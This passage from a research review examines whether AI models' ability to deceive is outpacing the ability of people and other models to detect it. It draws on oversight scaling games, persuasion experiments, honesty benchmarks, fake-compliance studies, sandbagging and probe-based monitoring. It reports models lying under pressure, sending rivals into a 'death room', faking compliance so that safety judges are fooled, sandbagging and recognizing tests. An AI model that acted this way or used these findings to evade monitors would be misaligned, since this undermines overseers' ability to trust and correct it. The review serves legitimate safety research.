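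If m_H is the deceiver's slope, m_G is the detector's, and general ability rises by Δ, the detector's rating minus the deceiver's changes by −m_H × Δ for a frozen detector and by (m_G − m_H) × Δ for an updated one. The change for a frozen detector doesn't depend on m_G, so a frozen detector loses ground whenever deceivers improve, even if new detectors are improving ten times as fast. We therefore have to compare the two slopes, not track a frozen detector's decline, to tell which side is improving faster.

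Companies may want a monitor that is cheaper, and so usually weaker, than the model it watches. Suppose the detector is always 400 general points behind the deceiver. With the same slopes, its rating starts 360 points lower than the deceiver's, and it wins 11% of games. After both have advanced by 400 general points, it wins 20%. Both would have to advance by 1,200 for it to reach 50%, so it can lose most of its games for a long time even though the trend favours it.

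Engels and colleagues also estimated that oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia and just over 51% in Debate when the first overseer is 400 general points weaker than the model it must ultimately control. These estimates assume a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, with the number of links chosen to give the best odds, so they are not win rates from single matches.

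### How much the slopes can bear

The general ratings of the 14 models spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. An estimate for a gap of 400 points therefore requires extending the lines beyond the largest gap between any two models in the study. Engels and colleagues assumed there would be no plateau when they made these estimates, although their own counting game shows that one can begin abruptly.

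Chatbot Arena ratings are also a doubtful measure of general ability, because voters reward answers they like. Engels and colleagues attribute some outliers in the counting game to this. If the errors are random, they should flatten the detector's line and the deceiver's by about the same proportion, without changing which is steeper. Errors that aren't random could be a bigger problem. For example, a confident, friendly manner may win votes on the website and also help a mafia member seem innocent, which would exaggerate the link between general ability and deception.

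The ratings also don't follow the order in which the models were released. The lowest-rated model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, is newer than Llama 3 70B, which is rated 104 points higher, so we can't convert the slopes into a rate of change per year.

All the models date from early 2025 or before, and none is a reasoning model, the type that made by far the best impostors in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us games. The sample therefore can't show whether training models to reason at length helps deceivers more than detectors.

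Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, because many of the models were private and they could not retrain them. They note that prompting may understate what an adversarial model could do. They also left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it refused to play so often.

An earlier study shows how refusals can distort a trend. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024), four models wrote misleading explanations for exam questions, and each then judged the answers after reading the explanations. More capable judges were fooled somewhat less often. More capable deceivers seemed much worse at fooling them, with a correlation of −0.87 between a deceiver's ability and its success. But GPT-3.5, the most capable of the four, had declined to argue for the wrong side in 15.8% of a hand-checked sample, compared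 with about 5% for the others. Removing such cases weakened the correlation to −0.46 (±0.26), so refusals may explain most of the apparent decline in skill.

### Debate and Mafia with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these ratings with newer models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of research on how safety problems change with scale, still cited only Engels and colleagues in October 2026 on how oversight's success depends on the gap in capability. Newer work addresses some of the same questions with different measures.

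*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and wrong solutions.

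| Debater | Judge | Problems | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (within chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (within chance) |

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so nearly all the gain came from a single independent criticism. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked the solutions much less after seeing the critic's objection, which they treated as one more opinion to summarize.

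After adding mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They wrote that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. The programming results fit this, since the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems by itself, while the other two could solve 59% and 52%. Such a threshold would also resemble the lower plateau in the fitted curves, where a detector gains nothing from being slightly more capable.

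These results are encouraging for detection, and the models are much newer. But neither debater was trying to deceive. The proposer argued for its own solution and the critic gave its own view, so the judges were mostly catching honest mistakes. The experiment also can't separate the two sides' rates of improvement, because it used only one judge per debater.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* comes closer to the original method. Its small version of Mafia comes down to a confrontation between a mafia member, a detective who knows who the mafia member is, and a villager who has to decide which of them to believe. Over 14,000 games with ten models, many from the middle of 2025, the study fitted three skills for each model with the formula

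ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where p is the mafia's chance of winning, m is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. Detection works differently here than in the Elo formula, where a better detector always wins more. If the detective is the more convincing speaker by one unit, raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafia's chance from 27% to 12%. If the mafia member is the more convincing by the same amount, it raises the mafia's chance from 73% to 88%. A villager who pays close attention to the arguments does worse when the liar argues better.

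The study found no consistent advantage for larger models in any of the three skills. As a villager, the lightweight Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when Anthropic released it in May 2025, did so in 50.6%, about the same as random voting, and ranked below models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study didn't fit the skills against general ability, so it has no slopes to compare with the earlier ones, but results this scattered don't fit well with the idea that detection skill rises steadily with general ability. Claude Sonnet 4 may have done poorly more because it tended to distrust other players than because it lacked intelligence. In one game, the detective named the mafia member at once, and Claude Sonnet 4 questioned why anyone would make such a bold claim so early. It then wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective,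 but voted to arrest her.

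## Persuasion and the human judge

In most of the games and debates so far, models tried to fool other models. Persuasion experiments test how well models of many sizes persuade people, often with thousands of participants. Persuasion overlaps with deception but isn't the same thing.

### Measuring a change of mind

To measure persuasion, researchers usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have them chat with a model that argues for it, and then ask them to rate it again. A control group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and afterwards the first group averages 52 and the control group 42. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 10 percentage points.

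A model can produce that effect honestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The 10 points would look the same whether the model had quoted real statistics or invented them.

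The Google DeepMind team also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. A company that only counts manipulative messages therefore measures propensity, and can't assume that the model with the higher count manipulates people more effectively.

### Model size, extra training and accuracy

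The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models talk to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.59 points to its effect on opinion. The average effect was 9.4 points, so doubling it through scale alone would take nearly a million times the computing power.

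Even this modest trend is doubtful for the models most people use. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that their developers had trained for conversation, each in a different way, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a margin of error from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, moved it by 10.5.

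The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o comes from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In their own post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift opinion most, and sent participants that reply. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

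The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The study therefore points to the number of claims, rather than lying, as the explanation for their persuasiveness. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims rose slightly but its persuasiveness did not. The study also doesn't establish which false claims a model had reason to think were false, so many may be hallucinations.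 With post-training held constant, larger models were more accurate.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) presents these results as a trend and states that persuasiveness rises with scale in both groups of models. For the developer-trained group, that claim is stronger than the underlying study supports. The trend also plots persuasiveness against computing power, not release date, so it can't show how fast persuasion is improving from year to year.

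Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares successive releases. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models". The comparison could have missed a small improvement, but the result doesn't support the idea that each generation is markedly better at manipulation than the last.

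### Newer models against expert persuaders

The most recent models are nevertheless very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. The models moved opinion by 13.9 points, while ordinary people moved it by 4.7 and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. After the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

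The 13.9 points and the 2025 figures don't establish a trend, because the two studies chose their issues differently. In the newer study, the debaters picked the ten issues because they expected to argue them well. The older study drew mostly on hundreds of issues that nobody had selected for that reason.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models limited to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters.

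The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

### When the model argues for something false

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing deception than a study of policy arguments could, since arguing for a policy isn't deception. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and, in most of the experiments, allowed it to lie. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

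In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. On average, then, the model gained no advantage from arguing for the truth, but the largest changes of mind were more common when it did. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% by that much.

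The last experiment used four newer models. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy, and includes the ordinary GPT-4o from the second experiment for comparison.

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
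| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the newer models moved people further towards a falsehood than GPT-4o had, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved them about twice as far. This is some evidence that models have become better at deceiving people, but the two experiments used separate groups of participants and somewhat different procedures, and neither had a control group. Costello and colleagues describe the three models' effects as broadly similar to GPT-4o's.

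GPT-5.2's result doesn't measure how well it could deceive, because the model usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions. The result reflects the model's propensity to deceive, which isn't changing in the same direction across the industry. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that newer GPT and Claude models attempt such persuasion less often than their predecessors, while newer Gemini models attempt it more often.

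There is also good reason to call much of this deception, not just error. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and its share of false claims when arguing for a conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so it must have been able to tell many of the false claims from true ones. The increase in belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the conspiracy.

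False statements weren't essential to persuasion, though. In the first experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points. A true claim can mislead when it lacks context, and checking each claim separately won't reveal that.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants also drafted a social media post before and after the conversation. Talking to a model that argued against the conspiracy cut the share who would post in favour of the conspiracy by 24 percentage points. Even the most effective models arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points, and that increase could have been due to chance.

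### How well people spot lies

The standard figure for human lie detection comes from Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which combined the results of 206 papers and reports. People without training or special aids judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies.

Nothing suggests that people have improved since. Two papers from October 2026 still describe unaided people as close to chance at detecting lies: *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) and *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). But that research is about people lying to people, and there is much less evidence on how well people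 judge statements written by models.

The limited evidence available suggests that people are poor at detecting inaccurate claims. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were barely related to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

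In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments higher than the truthful model's, and thought the two models were about equally unbiased. That may be because the misleading arguments supported theories that participants had picked and already half believed. Over all four experiments, ratings slightly favoured the models that argued against the conspiracy.

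None of these results is an accuracy rate that we can compare with 54%, because the participants were having a conversation and nobody had asked them to judge which statements were true. In a classic lie-detection experiment, judges know that some of the statements are lies. The persuasion experiments show how people do when they aren't looking for lies. That is probably closer to ordinary life but harder than the task of a reviewer whose job is to be suspicious.

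### Warnings, experience and training

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Readers also can't use such a label to identify false claims, because a model's true claims carry it too.

Experience with AI may give some protection against persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' data, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. But if experience makes people resist true and false arguments equally, it doesn't make them better at telling the two apart.

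Training and technique make people better at catching human liars. Loconte and colleagues cite reviews in which people who scored statements against fixed criteria, such as how much sensory detail they contain, judged correctly about 70% of the time. Interviewers who made lying mentally harder were right 71% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary interviews.

These techniques may not work on a language model. They assume that someone describing a real event draws on a memory, which leaves traces that an invented story lacks. A model didn't experience the event whether its account is true or invented, so the difference that a trained judge looks for may not exist.

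### Software for judging text, and a model that rewrites it

A judge could also run the text through a classifier. Loconte and colleagues combined results for 3,653 automated lie classifiers from 25 years of research. When half of the statements were lies, the classifiers were right 74.4% of the time on average, which is much better than unaided people do.

However, newer technology has hardly raised that figure. After adjusting for other differences between studies, the review estimated an accuracy of 79% for classifiers based on large language models and 80% for simple statistical ones. Data quality mattered more. Only about 12% of the papers used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify, and classifiers were less accurate on data from sources they weren't trained on. Loconte and colleagues conclude that automated and manual methods both have an accuracy ceiling of about 70%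 to 75%.

A classifier that gets 74% of both lies and truths right is far too inaccurate to be useful where lies are rare. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, fewer than three of every 1,000 statements it flags will be lies.

A liar can also get help rewording a statement. Pfründer and colleagues trained a classifier on short accounts of real and made-up events in people's lives. They then chose statements that the classifier had judged correctly and with confidence, and asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite them so that the classifier would reach the opposite verdict, with up to ten tries each.

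| Rewritten by | Lies that then passed as true | Truths that then looked like lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People succeeded about half the time, both at making a lie look true and at making a truth look like a lie. The model was far better than people at the first, which is the useful skill for someone who wants to deceive, but it almost never succeeded at the second.

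The classifier could still partly distinguish lies from truths. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after the people's rewriting, but only to 0.77 after the model's. The model got nearly all the lies past the classifier's threshold, but they scored, on the whole, as somewhat more suspicious than the truths. A stricter threshold would catch some of them again, but would also flag more truths as lies.

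The experiment provides little evidence about whether models are getting better at this. Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 because it had beaten two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Three models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, but these don't suggest that the newest models are the most dangerous. The lies also came from people, so the model was editing them rather than deceiving anyone on its own initiative.

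### Does a flat line open a gap?

The argument that AI deception is improving faster than human detection has problems on both the human side and the model side. It is based on the claims that people's accuracy at detecting lies has stayed near 54% for decades and that models keep getting more persuasive.

People detect lies barely better than a coin toss, so their accuracy has little room to fall. If they already miss half of all lies, a more skilled liar can't raise that share very far unless lies start to look more truthful than the truth. But a better liar can change people's minds by more each time. The damage could therefore grow even if the detection rate stays the same. That wouldn't mean detection was falling behind, since human detection was already close to chance before language models existed.

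AI persuasiveness isn't rising steadily either. Larger models bring small and shrinking gains, and Google found no significant improvement in its latest model at the time. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite theories of communication that put hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Post-training is the main reason to expect further increases, because it produced large gains without a larger model. Companies could also use it to make models more honest, as GPT-5.2's refusals suggest, so its effect on deception depends heavily on what they train for.

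Finally, an unaided person's ability to detect deception stays fixed, but people can use tools, so the fairer comparison is with a person who has the best tools available at the time. Elasky and colleagues found that model judges sometimes did much better when another model criticised the answer they were judging, and people might benefit too. Fact-checking is probably the most promising aid for text written by models, because it doesn't depend on how a liar sounds. In the 2025 persuasion study, a model with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Unlike the lie classifiers, such a tool may well improve as models do, though it will still miss false conclusions drawn from true statements.

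Costello and colleagues have the best evidence that a model can undo the effects of a misleading conversation. After each conversation in which a model had promoted a conspiracy, they told the participant about the deception, and a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the participant had talked to any model. But the researchers knew which conversations were misleading because they had set them up. Outside an experiment, someone or something would first have to identify the misleading conversations.

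## Lying under pressure and faked compliance

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told models which side to argue and measured how well they argued it. Honesty benchmarks measure how often a model says something it has reason to think is false when the truth is inconvenient. If that rate rose from one generation of models to the next, there would be more lies to catch, even if they were no more skilful.

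### Asking with and without pressure

To show that a model lied, a researcher needs to know what it would have said without a motive to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say with and without such a motive.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a verifiable fact. Some facts are public knowledge, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%, and others appear only in the model's instructions. The researchers first send the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false answer would be useful. Unless the instructions already supply the fact, the researchers then ask about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the extracted answers.

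A model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the truth. If the poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes this but writes 4% in a press release has lied, while a model that believes it was 4% and says so is honest but wrong. Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief don't count as lies.

Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten well-known models from early 2025 or earlier, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statements had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases, so the test seems to catch statements that the model can recognize as false.

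Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often under pressure. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

Part of that second trend may come from the scoring, which counts a lie only when a model has a consistent belief. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more chances to be scored as lying. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of questions and a large model on 90%, and each lies on half of those questions. Their lie rates would be 25% and 45%, even though they are equally willing to lie.

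Successive models from the same company don't show lying getting worse either. The rate fell from 33.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3 to 42.9% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o and the probably much larger GPT-4.5 were about level, at 44.5% and 43.5%. Ren and colleagues think the differences in honesty come largely from design decisions and later training.

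MASK also mixes different kinds of dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK's six types of pressure prompt. In one, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In another, a user asks for disinformation, and a model that agrees is helping the user mislead other people, which is different from lying to the user.

### Puzzles with no reason to lie

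*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* tests models without any pressure. Each prompt lists who can contact whom, and the model has to say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the right answer is no. After the model answers one of these, the researchers ask it about a section of the chain that is half as long and has the same missing link.

The study computes two scores for each model. The "deceptive behaviour" score is the share of broken chains where the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The study treats the short answer as the model's real belief. The "deceptive intention" score measures whether the model's errors lean one way:

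ρ = log(share of complete chains it gets right / share of broken chains it gets right).

A model that correctly judges 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones has a ratio of 2 and a positive score, which means it tends to invent links. A negative score means it tends to deny links that exist. The researchers asked each question in reverse as well and averaged the results, so that a preference for the word "yes" would cancel out.

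For most of the 16 models, both scores rose as the puzzles got longer. Among the eight open models, larger ones tended to score lower, but size explained only about a third of the variation (34% for behaviour and 36% for intention). With so few models, a relationship at least this strong would appear more than one time in ten even if size made no difference.

Newer models also generally had lower scores, with exceptions. Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5, while GPT-4.1 did worse overall than GPT-4o. But in puzzles with ten people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had almost the same behaviour score (0.269 and 0.280), and the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini both scored 0.

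It is doubtful that these scores measure deception. An honest model could easily miss a gap among dozens of shuffled facts and then find it in a shorter chain. The study argues that errors that consistently lean one way rule out random guessing, but a model might lean towards "yes" simply because it assumes a chain is complete until it finds a gap. A model is deceiving only if it has reason to think its answer is misleading when it gives it, and a later correct answer to an easier question doesn't establish that. The fall in scores over time may mostly reflect better reasoning.

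### A long project with a supervisor

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts models in a situation closer to ordinary work. One model carries out 14 linked tasks for a start-up company, from analysing user research to planning a launch, while a second model supervises. Events interrupt the work. For example, investors may threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks, or the research data may disappear. Afterwards a third model, the auditor, reads the record and marks each exchange as deceptive or not. Each tested model went through 20 such projects. The table lists the tested models in order of release.

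| Model | Released | Exchanges marked deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | March 2025 | 79.3% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 31.3% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 24.8% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 33.5% |
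| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 76.1% |

Newer models had slightly lower deception rates (the rank correlation between release date and deception rate is −0.30), but with eleven models this could easily be chance, and the release dates cover only nine months. DeepSeek's rate fell with each release. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had lower rates than GPT-4o, but its gpt-oss-120b, the newest of the four, had the highest.

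Unlike MASK, this method depends on a detector. The auditor can only count the deception it notices, so a model that deceived more skilfully would get a lower rate and look more honest. The auditor also flagged 7.1% more cases when it had the whole record up to each point than when it saw only the step after each event. Some of the flagged cases may have been honest errors, since most involved made-up information, and a model that invents a market figure may be hallucinating.

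The supervisor had less trust in the models that the auditor marked as deceptive more often. That suggests some of the deception was visible during the project, though poor work could also have lowered the supervisor's trust.

The rates also depend heavily on the test, so a trend assembled from different tests would be meaningless. GPT-4o deceived in 63.7% of exchanges here but lied in 44.5% of MASK's examples, and Xu and colleagues cite a rate of 29.3% on another benchmark, DeceptionBench.

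### Four Bridges and the models of 2026

*Four Bridges*, from November 2026, tests much newer models. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent scores two points if it has one to itself, one point if it shares with one other agent and nothing if it shares with more. The fourth room, the "death room", costs a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and it can warn the others, keep quiet or talk a rival into going there.

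Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 behaved deceptively in every game, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6%. The study included three models of different strength from each of two companies, and the stronger ones weren't more honest. Claude Sonnet 5, the weakest of the three Claude models, behaved deceptively in 59% of its games, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger than Terra, did so in 90%.

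However, the definition of deception is broad enough to include silence. An agent counts as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone else to the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. Those proposals also meet a stricter definition of deception, since the models had reason to think them misleading.

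Nobody told the models to deceive, but the rules encouraged it. Every agent was told to maximize its score, and the informed agent was also told that its knowledge was secret. A model may treat deception as a normal part of such a game.

When the researchers changed the prompt to tell all four agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, the rate fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But outright false statements became more common. They were the main form of deception in 42 of the 392 new games, 28 of them by Grok 4.6, compared with one of the 392 original games. In nearly all of these statements, the informed agent denied knowing anything. When the researchers instead told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%.

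The game also provides some evidence on detection. When the informed agent was honest, the other agents often doubted its warnings. Claude Opus 5 voiced doubt in 84% of such cases and Claude Fable 5 in 76%. These doubts were false positives, and agents that voiced them ended up in the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. The analysis covers only honest informants, so it can't show whether the suspicious models were also better at catching dishonest ones.

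### A rate that developers can change

These tests mostly measure propensity, which a developer may be able to reduce without making the model any worse at deceiving.

Four Bridges tried this on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, which behaved deceptively in 86% of its games. Steering the model, by pushing its activations in a direction associated with honesty while it ran, reduced the rate to 0%. Training it to answer honestly reduced the rate to 6%. The share of games in which the model had a food room to itself also fell, from 80% to 27% with steering and 37% with honesty training. The researchers think this was because the model had stopped deceiving, though they couldn't rule out some loss of ability.

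The rate of undetected deception is the rate at which a model deceives multiplied by the share of deceptions that the monitor misses. If a model deceives in 10% of conversations and the monitor misses 20% of those cases, undetected deception occurs in 2% of conversations. If the next model deceives in only 1% but the monitor misses 60% of those cases, the figure falls to 0.6%. Users are better off, even though detection has become much worse. But if someone instructs the new model to deceive, or a training mistake makes it deceive more often, the monitor will miss most of the deception.

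A lower rate may also overstate how much models have improved. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* tested 11 reasoning models for a range of risky behaviours and detected them at rates from 14.45% to 72.72%. Newer generations did much better, but the study suggests that they may increasingly recognize tests and adapt to them.

High lie rates give researchers examples to study. Anthropic got open models to lie in 12 settings to train detectors on the results. But to measure whether lies are getting harder to catch, researchers need to test how good the lies are.

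### Answers that only look harmful

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well models deceive and how well that deception can be detected. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers try to get around those refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Another model, the judge, usually reads the answer and decides whether the jailbreak worked. The paper found that some models, instead of refusing or complying, write an answer that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless. This is close to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but here the model is deceiving a malicious user.

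To measure willingness to do this, the researchers told more than 80 models they had to sacrifice honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness, and asked them to choose one. Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, reports that Grok 3 rarely chose to sacrifice honesty, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. It also reports that across 41 models, willingness correlated only weakly with general capability (0.21), which could be chance. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025) notes that a model's stated preference may not match what it does in practice.

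The researchers separately measured how well models could fake compliance. They told models to write convincing but useless answers, removed any refusals and gave the rest to eight judges. More capable models, as ranked by Chatbot Arena, fooled the judges more often, although they were not clearly more or less willing to fake compliance. Even two judges designed to check whether an answer was useful, and not just whether the model had complied, were fooled when they ran on GPT-5-mini.

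These judges are frozen detectors, so their growing failure rate shows the fakes became more convincing. It doesn't show how a judge rebuilt for each generation would do, although the result with GPT-5-mini suggests a newer model alone isn't enough. The task is also hard from the text alone, because non-experts can't tell whether a technical answer would work. A more capable model might also accidentally leave more useful material in its fakes, in which case the judges would be partly right.

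Probes did much better. Panfilov and colleagues trained one on activations from statements of fact that a model made when told to be honest or dishonest. The probe flagged 99.6% to 100% of the fake answers from three models with about 32 billion parameters each, and 0.5% to 4.8% of replies to ordinary requests.

That comparison may make the probe look better than it is. All the fakes answered harmful requests and all the ordinary replies answered harmless ones, so a probe that only reacted to harmful subjects would do just as well. The researchers ran a second test with mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful. The answers could be checked, and models got some problems wrong that they had solved in their ordinary form. Telling these errors from correct answers was harder, because both came from problems on the same theme. The probe was measured by its F1 score, which combines the share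 of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are right and has a maximum of 1. It scored above 0.75 on the larger models but failed on small ones.

There is some evidence that the probe picks up something that helps cause the behaviour. Steering a model along the probe's direction raised the share of new errors from about 52% to 96%, and steering it the opposite way reduced the share to 5%.

Reading the model's chain of thought worked about as well as the probe. Averaged over the models in the mathematics test, the probe had an F1 score of 0.49. GPT-5 scored 0.47 when it read the reasoning, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.44. Models often wrote down their intention to deceive, so even a weak monitor could find it. This suggests that the judges struggled mainly because they saw only the final answers.

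The probe's success may not carry over to other settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites two later studies in which probes had AUROCs of about 0.37, worse than guessing. One tested models further trained on tasks with checkable answers, and the other tested models prompted to deceive. In its own experiments, probes fitted only to cases where the model had followed its instructions scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted to a mixture of those cases and deceptive ones scored a perfect 1.

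## Sandbagging and hidden knowledge

Models that fake compliance give malicious users worse answers than they could. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability, when companies and governments test it for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Developers often use the results to decide which safeguards to add before release, so they may release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

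### Unable or unwilling

Suppose two models each solve 30% of the problems in a hacking test, but one is doing its best and the other could solve 70%. Their scores can't show which one is holding back, and if the stronger model makes believable mistakes, its written work may not show it either.

A model's ability is harder to establish than the beliefs that MASK checks. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that a sandbagging model performs below its ability, which the tester may not know.

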